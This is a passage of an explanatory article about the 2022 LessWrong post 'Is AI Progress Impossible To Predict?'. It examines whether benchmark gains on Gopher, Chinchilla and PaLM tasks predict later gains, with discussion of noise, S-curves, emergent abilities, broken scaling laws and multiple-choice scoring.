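# "Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?": whether gains on a benchmark at one model scale predict gains at the next

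## What the 2022 post measured and what it found

*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* is a post that a user named alyssavance published in May 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing AI and forecasting. It concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to write by predicting text. Researchers already knew that the average error of those predictions falls in a regular way as models grow. In the post, alyssavance asked whether particular skills improve regularly enough that one could plot a model's score on each kind of test against its size, extend the curve, and read off the size at which the score reaches human level. alyssavance concluded that they do not, because how much models had just improved on a task seemed to be no help in predicting how much the next, larger model would improve on it.

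alyssavance raised the question after a run of surprises, listing seven systems that laboratories had announced in the previous two months, including the language models Chinchilla and PaLM and the image generator DALL-E. Forecasters had also underestimated progress on at least one benchmark, an exam-style test called MMLU. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that Chinchilla scored 67.6% on it in March 2022. On average, 73 competitive forecasters had predicted a best score of 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023.

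### Loss and benchmarks

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and training consists of adjusting them. The training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token; lower is better. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates loss to scale: the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the total computation, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Kaplan and colleagues had published an influential one in 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted

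$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. For models of 417 million, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, with 300 billion training tokens each, the formula gives losses of about 2.42, 2.12 and 1.99. Anyone can put in a larger $N$ and get a forecast before paying for the training run.

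Researchers use benchmarks to test for abilities that loss doesn't measure, such as whether a model can pass a chemistry exam. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. Both of the main benchmarks in the post are divided into tasks, each with its own score.

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 57 tasks, in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Each task covers a subject, often at a stated level. "High School Psychology" resembles an Advanced Placement exam, while "Professional Psychology" draws on practice questions for a licensing exam. Graduate and undergraduate students gathered the questions from free online sources. Every question has four possible answers, so random guessing would score 25%, the chance level. Human experts would average an estimated 89.8%.

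BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark) is a looser collection of more than 160 tasks. The post uses 62 English multiple-choice tasks that Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) selected in *Scaling Language Models*. They include spotting irony, completing lines of Hindu chants, solving logic grid puzzles and deciding whether a sentence describes a cause or only a correlation. Questions have from two to thirty-four options, so the chance level differs from task to task.

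### Two gains per task

Rae and colleagues introduced Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. They also trained five smaller versions, the largest with 7.1 billion parameters, and trained all six models on 300 billion tokens from the same dataset. Apart from some training settings, the models differ only in size, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of scale. On BIG-bench and MMLU, the researchers showed each model five solved examples and then a new question with its answer options. They counted the option that the model assigned the highest probability as its answer.

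alyssavance's procedure was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet:

1. Copy the published scores of three models: a small one, the 7.1-billion model and Gopher. The small one was most likely the 417-million version, since alyssavance mentions "the 400M model" in the comments.
2. For each task, subtract the small model's score from the 7.1-billion model's score. This is the first gain.
3. Subtract the 7.1-billion model's score from Gopher's. This is the second gain.
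4. Plot one gain against the other, with one point per task, and fit a straight line through the points.

The points on the graph don't climb from the lower left to the upper right, as they would if tasks that had been improving quickly kept doing so. Four tasks from the Gopher paper show why. The scores are percentages, and the last column gives the second gain that a line fitted to all 62 tasks predicts from the first.

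| BIG-bench task | 417M | 7.1B | 280B | First gain | Second gain | Predicted second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Knowledge | 27.3 | 53.0 | 93.9 | +25.8 | +40.9 | +18.1 |
| Intent Recognition | 35.6 | 66.5 | 88.7 | +30.9 | +22.2 | +19.4 |
| Riddle Sense | 34.1 | 22.7 | 68.2 | −11.4 | +45.5 | +9.1 |
| GRE Reading Comprehension | 27.3 | 50.0 | 27.3 | +22.7 | −22.7 | +17.4 |

On General Knowledge and Intent Recognition, a large gain was followed by another large gain, as one might hope. Performance on Riddle Sense fell and then rose sharply. On GRE Reading Comprehension, the 7.1-billion-parameter model gained almost 23 points, but the gain disappeared with Gopher, which is about forty times its size.

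The correlation coefficient $r$ sums up such a graph in one number. With first gains $x_i$, second gains $y_i$ and averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The correlation coefficient $r$ ranges from −1, when the points fall exactly on a descending line, to 1, when they fall exactly on a rising one. A value of 0 means there is no linear relation. The square of $r$, written $R^2$, is the share of the variation in the second gain that the fitted line accounts for. Across the 62 tasks in the Gopher table, $r$ is about 0.15 and $R^2$ is about 0.02.

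Knowing a task's first gain is almost no help in predicting its second. The average second gain was 12.9 points, and guessing 12.9 for every task gives a root-mean-square error of about 14.3 points. Predicting each second gain from the first with the fitted line lowers the error only to about 14.2.

This test is narrower than alyssavance's original question. Someone drawing a curve for a task would use its score at every available model size, and would care about how high the scores are as well as how fast they rise. The gain-to-gain correlation uses only the differences between scores at three sizes.

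### The five comparisons

alyssavance ran the same procedure on five sets of scores.

| Models | Benchmark | Tasks | Result in the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Gopher version → 7.1B → Gopher 280B | BIG-bench | 62 | No correlation |
| Small Gopher version → 7.1B → Gopher 280B | MMLU | 57 | No correlation |
| Smaller Gopher version → Gopher 280B → Chinchilla 70B | Apparently BIG-bench | Apparently 62 | No correlation |
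| PaLM 8B → 62B → 540B | BIG-bench | Not stated | $R^2$ = 0.04 |
| PaLM 8B → 62B → 540B | Language-understanding tasks | 30 | No correlation |

On MMLU, nearly all the improvement came in the second step. The 7.1-billion-parameter model averaged 29.5%, a few points above guessing, and Gopher averaged 60.0%. The change varied widely by subject. Between those two models, the score on high school psychology rose from 31.4% to 81.8%, while the score on abstract algebra fell from 28.0% to 25.0%.

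The Chinchilla comparison differs from the others because Chinchilla is not a scaled-up Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues built it to show that laboratories had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using a tenfold increase in computation mostly to make the model larger, with 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as roughly 20 training tokens per parameter; Gopher was trained on about one token per parameter.

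DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same computation as Gopher, around 6 × 10²³ FLOP, but gave it a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the data (1.4 trillion tokens). The team also switched to a different optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, and slightly changed the proportions of the training data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU tasks and 58 of the 62 BIG-bench tasks.

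A task's gain between Gopher and Chinchilla therefore reflects a better use of the same amount of computation. There is no strong reason to expect the tasks that gain most from extra parameters to also gain most from extra text, and on BIG-bench they did not. In the two papers' tables, the correlation between the gain from the 7.1-billion-parameter model to Gopher and the gain from Gopher to Chinchilla is −0.01, but this is little evidence about ordinary scaling.

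The third family, PaLM, again allows a comparison between model sizes. *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) announced Google's 540-billion-parameter model in April 2022, and the accompanying paper also gave results for versions with 8 and 62 billion parameters. The steps between sizes are about eightfold and then ninefold, which is more even than Gopher's seventeenfold and then thirty-ninefold. On BIG-bench, the PaLM comparison produced the only figure alyssavance gave in the text, an $R^2$ of 0.04, which corresponds to a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.2. A separate set of 30 language-understanding tasks gave, in alyssavance's words, "the same thing".

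The post somewhat overstates these results. alyssavance wrote of "exactly zero predictive power" and likened the consistency of the result to a law of statistical thermodynamics, but correlations of 0.15 and 0.2 are weak, not exactly zero. The five comparisons also aren't independent of each other, because they come from three groups of models and three of the comparisons use Gopher's scores.

### How alyssavance interpreted the result

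alyssavance admitted to being unsure what to make of it, and considered two explanations before setting both aside.

One reason to expect a positive correlation was that tasks differ in difficulty. Before running the numbers, alyssavance had expected easy tasks to improve quickly with scale and hard ones slowly, so that easy tasks would show large gains at both steps and hard tasks small gains at both. The Gopher results show some of this pattern. Rae and colleagues noted that scale helped most with knowledge-heavy subjects such as medicine and the humanities, and much less with mathematics and logic. A BIG-bench task on formal fallacies stayed between 50% and 52% at all six model sizes. But such differences were too weak, or too mixed up with other effects, to show in the overall correlation.

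The other explanation was noise. Suppose that all tasks are about equally hard, and that each training run randomly shifts a model's scores above or below their true values. If the middle model happened to score too high on a task, the first gain would be too large, and the second would probably be too small because the next model's score was unlikely to be inflated as well. This is regression to the mean, and it would make the correlation between the two gains negative. GRE Reading Comprehension looks like an example, but alyssavance did not find a negative correlation across the tasks as a whole.

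One effect raises the correlation and the other lowers it, so the two could cancel. alyssavance recognized this but thought it unlikely that they would cancel exactly every time. That argument depends on the correlations being exactly zero, because rough cancellation would be enough to produce correlations near zero.

Instead of these explanations, alyssavance tentatively offered two comparisons. The first was with a stock market index, or technically a submartingale, which is a random process whose expected next value is never below its present one. An index tends to rise over the years, but its latest movement doesn't predict its next one. The second was with company profits. According to alyssavance's account of the literature, some companies grow quickly and others slowly, but a company's recent growth doesn't predict its future growth. Both comparisons allow for a reliable upward trend,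 and the Gopher scores had one, with 52 of the 62 BIG-bench tasks improving between the 7.1-billion-parameter model and Gopher. But alyssavance could not find a way to tell from past gains which tasks would improve most.

Readers both praised and criticized the post. LessWrong's moderators curated it, or featured it for the site's readers, and praised the empirical work and how commenters had examined the data. One reader called it one of the most interesting empirical results of recent months. Several later posts on LessWrong and the related Effective Altruism Forum link to it, including one on AI timelines in June 2022 and one on forecasting AI from computing power in May 2023.

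At readers' request, alyssavance shared the raw numbers in a spreadsheet, then added further checks to the post as readers suggested them. The correlation was again about zero when the Gopher figures were converted to logits, which stretch out differences near 0% and 100%. In a separate check of the smallest Gopher models, the correlation was negative. Much of the discussion was about whether anyone could have detected a pattern in scores this noisy, from so few models, even if one existed.

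## What a correlation near zero can and cannot show

The post's title is about AI progress in general, but its evidence is a handful of correlations between gains. To generalize from them, alyssavance assumed that steady differences between tasks would make large gains follow large gains, that noise could not have hidden such a pattern, and that someone who can't predict the next gain on a task can't forecast performance on that task. Commenters on LessWrong disputed all three assumptions, and much of the thread was about noise.

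### Noise in the middle score

Suppose a task has true scores $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$ at the three model sizes, where "true" means the average over many equally good sets of questions and many training runs. The published scores add errors $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$. The two observed gains are then

$$x = (t_2 - t_1) + e_2 - e_1, \qquad y = (t_3 - t_2) + e_3 - e_2$$

The middle model's error, $e_2$, raises one gain and lowers the other by the same amount. If the errors are independent of each other and of the true gains, and each has variance $\sigma^2$, then

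$$\text{Cov}(x, y) = \text{Cov}(\text{true gains}) - \sigma^2$$

Noise also adds $2\sigma^2$ to the variance of each gain. If the true gain is the same on every task, the measured gains differ only because of noise, and their correlation is $-\sigma^2 / 2\sigma^2 = -0.5$. This regression to the mean occurs even without selecting tasks, because the error in the middle score affects both gains on every task. One commenter thought it would appear only if alyssavance had picked out tasks with unusually large first gains.

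Education researchers had met the same problem twenty years earlier. In *Volatility in School Test Scores*, Kane and Staiger (2002) showed that the correlation between a school's score changes in consecutive years is −0.5 if all change is temporary, like the effect of a dog barking outside on test day, and 0 if changes last but each year's change is independent of the one before. They found correlations between −0.25 and −0.4 in North Carolina's fourth-grade scores and inferred that 50 to 80% of the variation in yearly changes was temporary.

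Their model assumes that lasting changes are unrelated from year to year. Under that assumption, a correlation of zero means that there is no noise and that lasting changes can't be predicted from earlier ones, which is close to alyssavance's comparison with a stock market index. But if lasting changes are positively related, noise can bring the correlation down to zero, and we can't tell from the correlation alone which case we are in.

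Comparing two gains that have no score in common avoids the shared error. Linn and Haug (2002) did this with four years of reading scores from Colorado schools and found a near-zero correlation between the gain from year 1 to year 2 and the gain from year 3 to year 4. For Gopher, one could compare the gain from 417 million to 1.4 billion parameters with the gain from 7.1 billion to 280 billion. Noise would still pull that correlation towards zero, but would no longer push it below zero.

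### Could noise and real differences cancel?

alyssavance knew that noise pushes the correlation down, and used this as the main reply to commenters who blamed noise. In a simulation of 60 tasks with varying amounts of noise, very noisy scores gave a negative correlation, and a value of exactly zero was unusual. One commenter turned the argument around: if pure noise gives a negative correlation, then a correlation near zero means that there is some real pattern in the gains, just about enough to offset the noise.

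The cancellation doesn't have to be exact. Suppose true gains have a standard deviation of 7 points at both steps and a correlation of 0.5, so a task's past gain helps predict its next one. Their covariance is 0.5 × 7 × 7 = 24.5. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 points has a variance of 25, which lowers the observed covariance to −0.5 and raises the variance of each gain to 49 + 50 = 99. The observed correlation is then about −0.005. Other amounts of noise give the following results.

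| Noise in each score (points) | Expected gain-to-gain correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 |
| 3 | +0.23 |
| 4 | +0.10 |
| 5 | −0.005 |
| 6 | −0.10 |
| 8 | −0.22 |

With 62 independent tasks and no underlying correlation, the observed correlation would fall between about −0.25 and +0.25 in 95% of samples. In this example, noise anywhere from about 3 to 8.5 points gives an expected correlation inside that range. A correlation near zero is therefore not much of a coincidence, and because the post's five comparisons overlap, they don't amount to five separate coincidences.

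The BIG-bench scores are also compatible with anything from no relation between true gains to a fairly strong one. Across the 62 tasks, the first gains have a standard deviation of about 9 points, the second gains about 14, and the observed correlation is 0.15. If the scores had no noise, 0.15 would be the estimate of the true correlation. If the noise in each score had a standard deviation of 4 points, the estimate would be about 0.4, and with 5 points it would be about 0.65. These estimates are unreliable, because the observed correlation is uncertain by about 0.25 in either direction.

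### How much noise was there?

The figure of 5 points comes from a standard formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is 5 points for 100 questions at 50% accuracy. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* gives a minimum of 100 test questions per subject, and a commenter noted that the largest subject has 1,534, for which the error would be only 1.3 points. Some BIG-bench tasks seem to be much smaller. The Gopher models' scores on GRE Reading Comprehension, 27.3%, 50.0% and 27.3%, are what 6, 11 and 6 correct answers out of 22 would give. If the task has 22 questions, the error at 50% accuracy is almost 11 points, and the large gain and equally large loss on that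 task may mean very little.

The formula overstates the noise in gains, though, because all the models answer the same questions. If a task happens to contain easy questions, every model's score rises, and subtracting one score from another removes this shared error. Miller recommends comparing models question by question for this reason. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb on many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models is about equal to the variance of one model alone. It would be twice as large if the errors were independent, so about half of the error variance is shared. In the worked example, this reduces the noise that affects gains from 5 points to about 3.5 and raises the expected correlation from −0.005 to about +0.16.

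Other sources of noise have the opposite effect. The pseudonymous writer Gwern pointed out in the comments that retraining the same model with a different random seed would produce somewhat different scores on the same questions. Later researchers have measured this noise directly, but nobody in the thread had results from a second training run of Gopher to compare with the first.

The forecasting researcher Tamay Besiroglu pointed out the negative correlation among the smallest Gopher models, which shows what happens when noise dominates. alyssavance suggested in the post that scale might not help at all at that size, which would make the differences between models noise. The MMLU scores from Rae and colleagues support this. The averages at 417 million, 1.4 billion and 7.1 billion parameters were 25.7%, 27.3% and 29.5%, all close to chance. Across 46 of the 57 subjects, the correlation between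 the gains at those two steps is about −0.6, close to the −0.5 that pure noise would produce, and it implies noise of about 5 points in the 1.4-billion-parameter scores.

Some of this noise is probably not random guessing. On questions about human aging, the three models scored 21.1%, 12.1% and 37.2%. Someone guessing at random on 100 questions would almost never score as low as 12%. As one commenter put it, the outputs of small models can be arbitrary without being random. For example, a model that favours one answer letter would do badly on subjects where that letter is rarely correct.

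This makes the post's MMLU comparison nearly useless as a test. Its predictor is the gain from a model that scored at about chance to one that scored only slightly above it. Those gains have a standard deviation of about 6 points, roughly what we would expect for the difference between two rounds of guessing on 100 questions. alyssavance replied that the scores of the 400-million and 7-billion models, converted to logits, were significantly different ($p = 6 \times 10^{-7}$), but such a test can detect a small average improvement without showing which subjects improved. If those first gains were entirely noise, their expected correlation with the next gains would be about −0.2. The observed correlation is about −0.03, and the two values are hard to tell apart with only 57 tasks.

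### S-curves

Several commenters gave an explanation that needs no noise. They expected a task's score to follow an S-curve as models grow, staying flat while models are too small to do the task, then rising, then levelling off once they have mastered it. The usual formula is the logistic function,

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(x - m)}}$$

where $x$ is the logarithm of the model's size, $k$ is the steepness of the curve and $m$ is its midpoint, the size at which the score reaches 50%. Three imaginary tasks show what this does to gains. They have the same steepness ($k = 4$ for each tenfold increase in size), and differ only in their midpoints.

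| Midpoint | 417M | 7.1B | 280B | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 17.9% | 96.8% | 100.0% | +78.8 | +3.2 |
| 7.1 billion parameters | 0.7% | 50.0% | 99.8% | +49.3 | +49.8 |
| 30 billion parameters | 0.1% | 7.6% | 98.0% | +7.5 | +90.4 |

These curves are perfectly regular, yet the largest first gain is followed by the smallest second gain. With other midpoints, the relation could be reversed.

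One commenter proposed that a model is either failing at a task, learning it quickly, or at its plateau. If larger models never fall back to an earlier state, three model sizes can pass through these states in ten ways. By the commenter's count, four of these favour a positive correlation between successive gains, four favour none, and two favour a slightly negative one. All four positive cases need the middle model to be in the learning state. If performance climbs from failure to plateau within a hundredfold increase in size, two consecutive models will rarely both be learning the task, which mostly rules out three of the positive cases. The sizes in the Gopher comparison are 17 and 39 times apart, so the middle model would often not be in the learning state.

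The count is rough, because a correlation compares each gain with the average gain. A task that all three models do badly on pushes the correlation up, because its gains are below average at both steps, while a task whose score jumps at only one step pushes it down. Steep curves can therefore produce a positive, negative or near-zero correlation, depending on how many tasks are too hard for all three models, how many are already near the maximum score and how many are in between. Another commenter tried to work out the result for logistic curves with random midpoints and slopes, but gave up on the explanation halfway through for much the same reason.

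The commenter who proposed the three states also took the result as evidence for a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from weak to very strong abilities in a short time. They reasoned that doing a task as well as possible would take little more than doing it at all. This argument works only if steep curves cause the near-zero correlation, and noise explains the correlation equally well.

### Why logits should have helped

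The S-curve explanation can be tested by converting each score $p$ to its logit, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which turns a logistic curve into the straight line $k(x - m)$. The gain between two sizes is then $k$ times the distance between them on the logarithmic scale, and does not depend on the midpoint $m$. In logits, all three tasks in the table have a first gain of 4.92 and a second gain of 6.38. If tasks differ in steepness, a steeper task gains more at both steps, and without noise the correlation between the two gains would be exactly 1.

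alyssavance's null result with logits is therefore stronger evidence for the post's conclusion than the original graphs, because it removes the explanation that tasks were simply at different points on similar curves. alyssavance also noted that few scores were above 90%, so ceilings couldn't have mattered much.

Floors set by guessing could have mattered, however. With four answer options, the curve runs from 25% to 100%, and the ordinary logit no longer straightens it. If the imaginary tasks had four options, the first gain would be 1.58 logits for the task with a midpoint of 7.1 billion parameters and 0.28 for the one with a midpoint of 30 billion, though their curves are equally steep. The gain would again depend on the midpoint, so the test can again miss a regular pattern.

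The remedy is to rescale scores so that chance level counts as zero before taking logits. This often fails with noisy scores, because a score below chance, such as the 12.1% on human aging, has no logit after rescaling. As a compromise for MMLU, alyssavance subtracted 14%, the lowest score among the three models compared, and the correlation stayed at zero. (The 12.1% came from the 1.4-billion model, which was not one of the three.) But that floor is 11 points too low for a model that is only guessing. Another commenter rescaled PaLM's scores on the language-understanding tasks to a range of about 13% to 95% and found slightly more predictive power, though it was "still confusingly low". Taking logits doesn't remove noise either, so the middle model's error still pushes the correlation down.

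### Two steps from one family of models

Gwern's main complaint was that the comparison uses only two steps, which show little of the trend because scaling laws describe changes over many orders of magnitude. Gwern also objected to treating the 62 tasks as 62 observations, since they all come from the same three models and in that sense are a single observation. Splitting the tasks into their individual questions would not produce 100,000 observations either.

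alyssavance answered that the division into tasks isn't arbitrary. Two questions from the same BIG-bench task, such as two sentences to classify as causal or correlative, are much more alike than two questions chosen at random. That is a good reason to treat tasks as meaningful units, but it doesn't make them independent. If one training run happens to produce a model that is unusually good at arithmetic, all the tasks with arithmetic in them will shift together. Should 62 related tasks carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, the range of correlations compatible with zero would widen from ±0.25 to about ±0.44. And even a perfectly measured correlation for Gopher would describe only one family of models.

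### Gains, levels and curves

Someone who can't predict a model's next gain on a task may still be able to predict its next score. For example, current scores across a set of tasks might have a standard deviation of 20 points, while the next gains have a standard deviation of 10 points and are unrelated to anything that came before. The correlation between successive gains would be zero, but current scores would still account for 80% of the variance in the next scores (400 out of 500), because tasks that are easy now would mostly still be easy later. A forecaster who wants to know which exams a future model will pass cares about gains only because they help predict scores.

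One commenter checked this on MMLU by predicting the largest model's score on each subject from the scores of smaller models. The next-largest model's scores explained 7% of the variance, and using three smaller models raised this only to 8%. The commenter first saw this as support for alyssavance, but then added that the smaller models scored at about chance, so there was little in their results to predict from. The smaller versions of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had also scored at about chance. Versions with up to 13 billion parameters averaged about 25% on MMLU and the 175-billion version averaged 43.9%, but no one could have told from the smaller versions' scores which subjects would rise.

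Drawing a whole curve for each task, as alyssavance originally had in mind, takes more data than the test used. Just before Gopher, a forecaster would have had two scores per task. Even if the curve is logistic and the chance level is known, two points can't determine its three unknowns, which are steepness, midpoint and ceiling. The commenter with the three-state account expected that models spaced more closely in size would reveal the pattern, though mainly to the laboratories that train them, since outsiders see only the few published sizes. Another option is to forecast an average over many tasks, which Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* later described as rising smoothly with scale.

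## Why single tasks are harder to predict than loss

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but the score on a single task can stay flat, jump or fall. Some researchers think models acquire certain abilities suddenly. Others attribute the irregularity to scoring, which can make steady improvement look abrupt, or to chance, since two training runs of the same model can end with different abilities. If the cause is scoring or chance, forecasters can switch to a better score or average over several training runs, but they can do little about an ability that appears without warning.

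### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), published a month after the post, called the sudden cases emergent abilities. It defined these as abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would miss them. One example is an arithmetic test that includes adding and subtracting three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of computation, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models improved sharply only at about 10²³ FLOP (68 billion parameters), so the threshold depends on the model as well as the task. The paper also includes MMLU, because models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing on average.

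A flat curve can mislead even a model's developers. The largest GPT-3 model scored at about chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Wei and colleagues point out that Google later scored well above chance with PaLM, mainly by making the same general kind of model larger.

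Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. An arithmetic answer, for example, usually counts as correct only if every digit is correct. A model that gets each digit right independently with probability $p$ gets all $L$ digits right with probability $p^L$. For a five-digit answer, raising $p$ from 50% to 70% and then to 90% raises the score from 3% to 17% and then to 59%. Per-digit accuracy rises by 20 points each time, but the second gain in the score is three times the first. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, the jumps turned into gradual curves.

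Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. On six emergent BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were close to random. But they could not predict from this improvement the model size at which scores would rise. Jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require a model to get a long answer exactly right.

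Later work further challenged the idea that better metrics make the jumps disappear. One of the partial-credit scores was token edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to correct an answer. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that on a word-unscrambling task, this score correlated poorly with the share of exactly correct answers. A forecaster could therefore predict token edit distance well and still not know how many words the model will unscramble.

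*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured performance on MMLU with continuous metrics, including the probability of the correct answer, instead of accuracy. Performance still began to improve only once a model's training loss had fallen below a threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer, the type of network behind these language models, needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty. The jump on this task is in what the model can do, so it doesn't depend on the metric.

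The argument about long answers can't explain the post's Gopher results, because both benchmarks were multiple-choice. Real thresholds could explain them if different tasks have thresholds at different model sizes. The dispute was still open in October 2026, when *Agentic Large Language Models* described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

### Breaks in the curve

Even if some jumps are real, a flexible enough formula might predict them. A power law, the kind of formula used for loss, is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several such lines with smooth bends, or breaks:

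$$y = a + b x^{-c_0} B_1 B_2 \cdots B_n, \qquad B_i = \left[1 + (x/d_i)^{1/f_i}\right]^{-c_i f_i}$$

Here $y$ is a measure of performance such as the error rate, $x$ is the quantity being scaled, and $a$ is the limit that $y$ approaches. The constants $b$ and $c_0$ set the height and slope of the first line. Each of the $n$ breaks adds a factor $B_i$, in which $d_i$ is the break's position, $c_i$ is the change in slope and $f_i$ is the width of the bend. A smaller $f_i$ makes the bend sharper. With enough breaks the formula can fit almost any smooth curve, so it should be judged by how well it extrapolates. When Caballero and colleagues varied the amount of training data, it extrapolated more accurately than four rival formulas on 15 of 20 language tasks, ten of them from BIG-bench.

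However, the formula needs many data points. A curve with one break has six unknown constants, so fitting it to a single task takes at least six model sizes, and more if the scores are noisy. The Gopher family has six, and the post's comparison used three. Caballero and colleagues also found that results usually vary more between training runs when plotted against the number of parameters, as they were in the post. On some tasks, scores from seven GPT-3 models were enough to predict the score of an eighth model more than ten times larger, but they wrote that many other tasks would require considerably more than seven.

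Researchers studied the limits of extrapolation with a small transformer that learned to add four-digit numbers. Its performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples. Although they averaged each data point over more than 1,000 training runs, they could predict the rest of the curve only if their data extended to at least 720 examples. When they repeated the test with noiseless points generated from the fitted curve, they still needed data extending to at least 415 examples. So even eliminating the noise with unlimited training runs would not have let them predict this curve from well before the improvement sped up.

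They concluded that nobody has a way to extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far beyond the largest model or dataset in the fit. Ethan Caballero later cited the paper's section on this, "The Limit of the Predictability of Scaling Behavior", in a comment on a document that revisited alyssavance's post. The same limit applies to a newer formula that lets model size, data and training steps vary together. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to predict progress on a puzzle in which a network must discover which 4 of 40 bits determine the answer. The network shows no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps. The formula extrapolated past each break only when some of the fitted points were close enough to it.

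Like steep S-curves, sharp breaks could produce the post's result even without noise. But the addition experiment varied the number of training examples for one tiny model, so it doesn't show how many of Gopher's tasks had such breaks.

### From probability to accuracy

Multiple-choice tests have their own scoring problem, which bears directly on the post. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, a paper they revised in 2025, followed the calculation of a score step by step to find where predictability is lost. For a single question, the steps are:

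1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, out of everything it could write next. This is the loss on that answer with the sign reversed.
2. Convert the logarithm back to a probability, $p_{\text{right}}$.
3. Divide it by the total probability of the listed choices, $p_{\text{right}} / \sum_i p_i$. This gives the right answer's share.
4. Score 1 if the right answer has the largest share, and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the average of these scores over all questions.

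The third step takes the wrong answers into account. Suppose three models of increasing size answer the same question with the following invented probabilities. Most of the probability goes to words that aren't among the answer choices.

| Model | Right answer | Strongest wrong answer | Other two choices together | Log-probability of right answer | Right answer's share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
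| Small | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −3.91 | 50% | 1 |
| Medium | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −2.81 | 37.5% | 0 |
| Large | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 | −1.61 | 80% | 1 |

The right answer becomes about three times as likely at each step, so its log-probability rises almost in a straight line. But the medium model gives one of the wrong answers an even higher probability, so it gets the question wrong. The gains in score are −1 and then +1, and nobody could have predicted them from the probability of the right answer alone.

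Schaeffer and colleagues tested how often this matters in five families of models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, treating each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately. They included partly trained versions of some models to cover more levels of computation. For every question, they calculated the correlation between computation and the result of each step. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Converting it to an ordinary probability made no difference, because they were correlating ranks, which the conversion doesn't change. Once the calculation included the wrong choices, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks followed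 a similar pattern.

The correlations barely changed when Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the right answer's share with the Brier score, a continuous score that still depends on the wrong choices. It adds up the squared differences between the shares a model gives to the choices and the ideal shares, which are 100% for the right answer and 0% for the others, so it rewards a model for being nearly right. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of each wrong choice as well. Right and wrong choices tended to become more likely together, but for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

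They also argue that these fluctuations don't average out over a benchmark. This is true in that accuracy can't be calculated from the average probability of the right answers. But when one question flips from right to wrong and another from wrong to right, the changes cancel in the overall score. Flips therefore matter most on tasks with few questions. On a task with 22 questions, a single flip moves the score by 4.5 percentage points.

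Competition from wrong choices fits the post better than the other explanations that involve scoring. Rae and colleagues scored Gopher in the same way, so this competition must have affected the scores that alyssavance compared. It is unknown how much of the near-zero correlation this explains. Schaeffer and colleagues tested models with at most 13 billion parameters, and they measured how scores on single questions change with compute, not whether tasks that gain more at one scale also gain more at the next.

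### Chance in training

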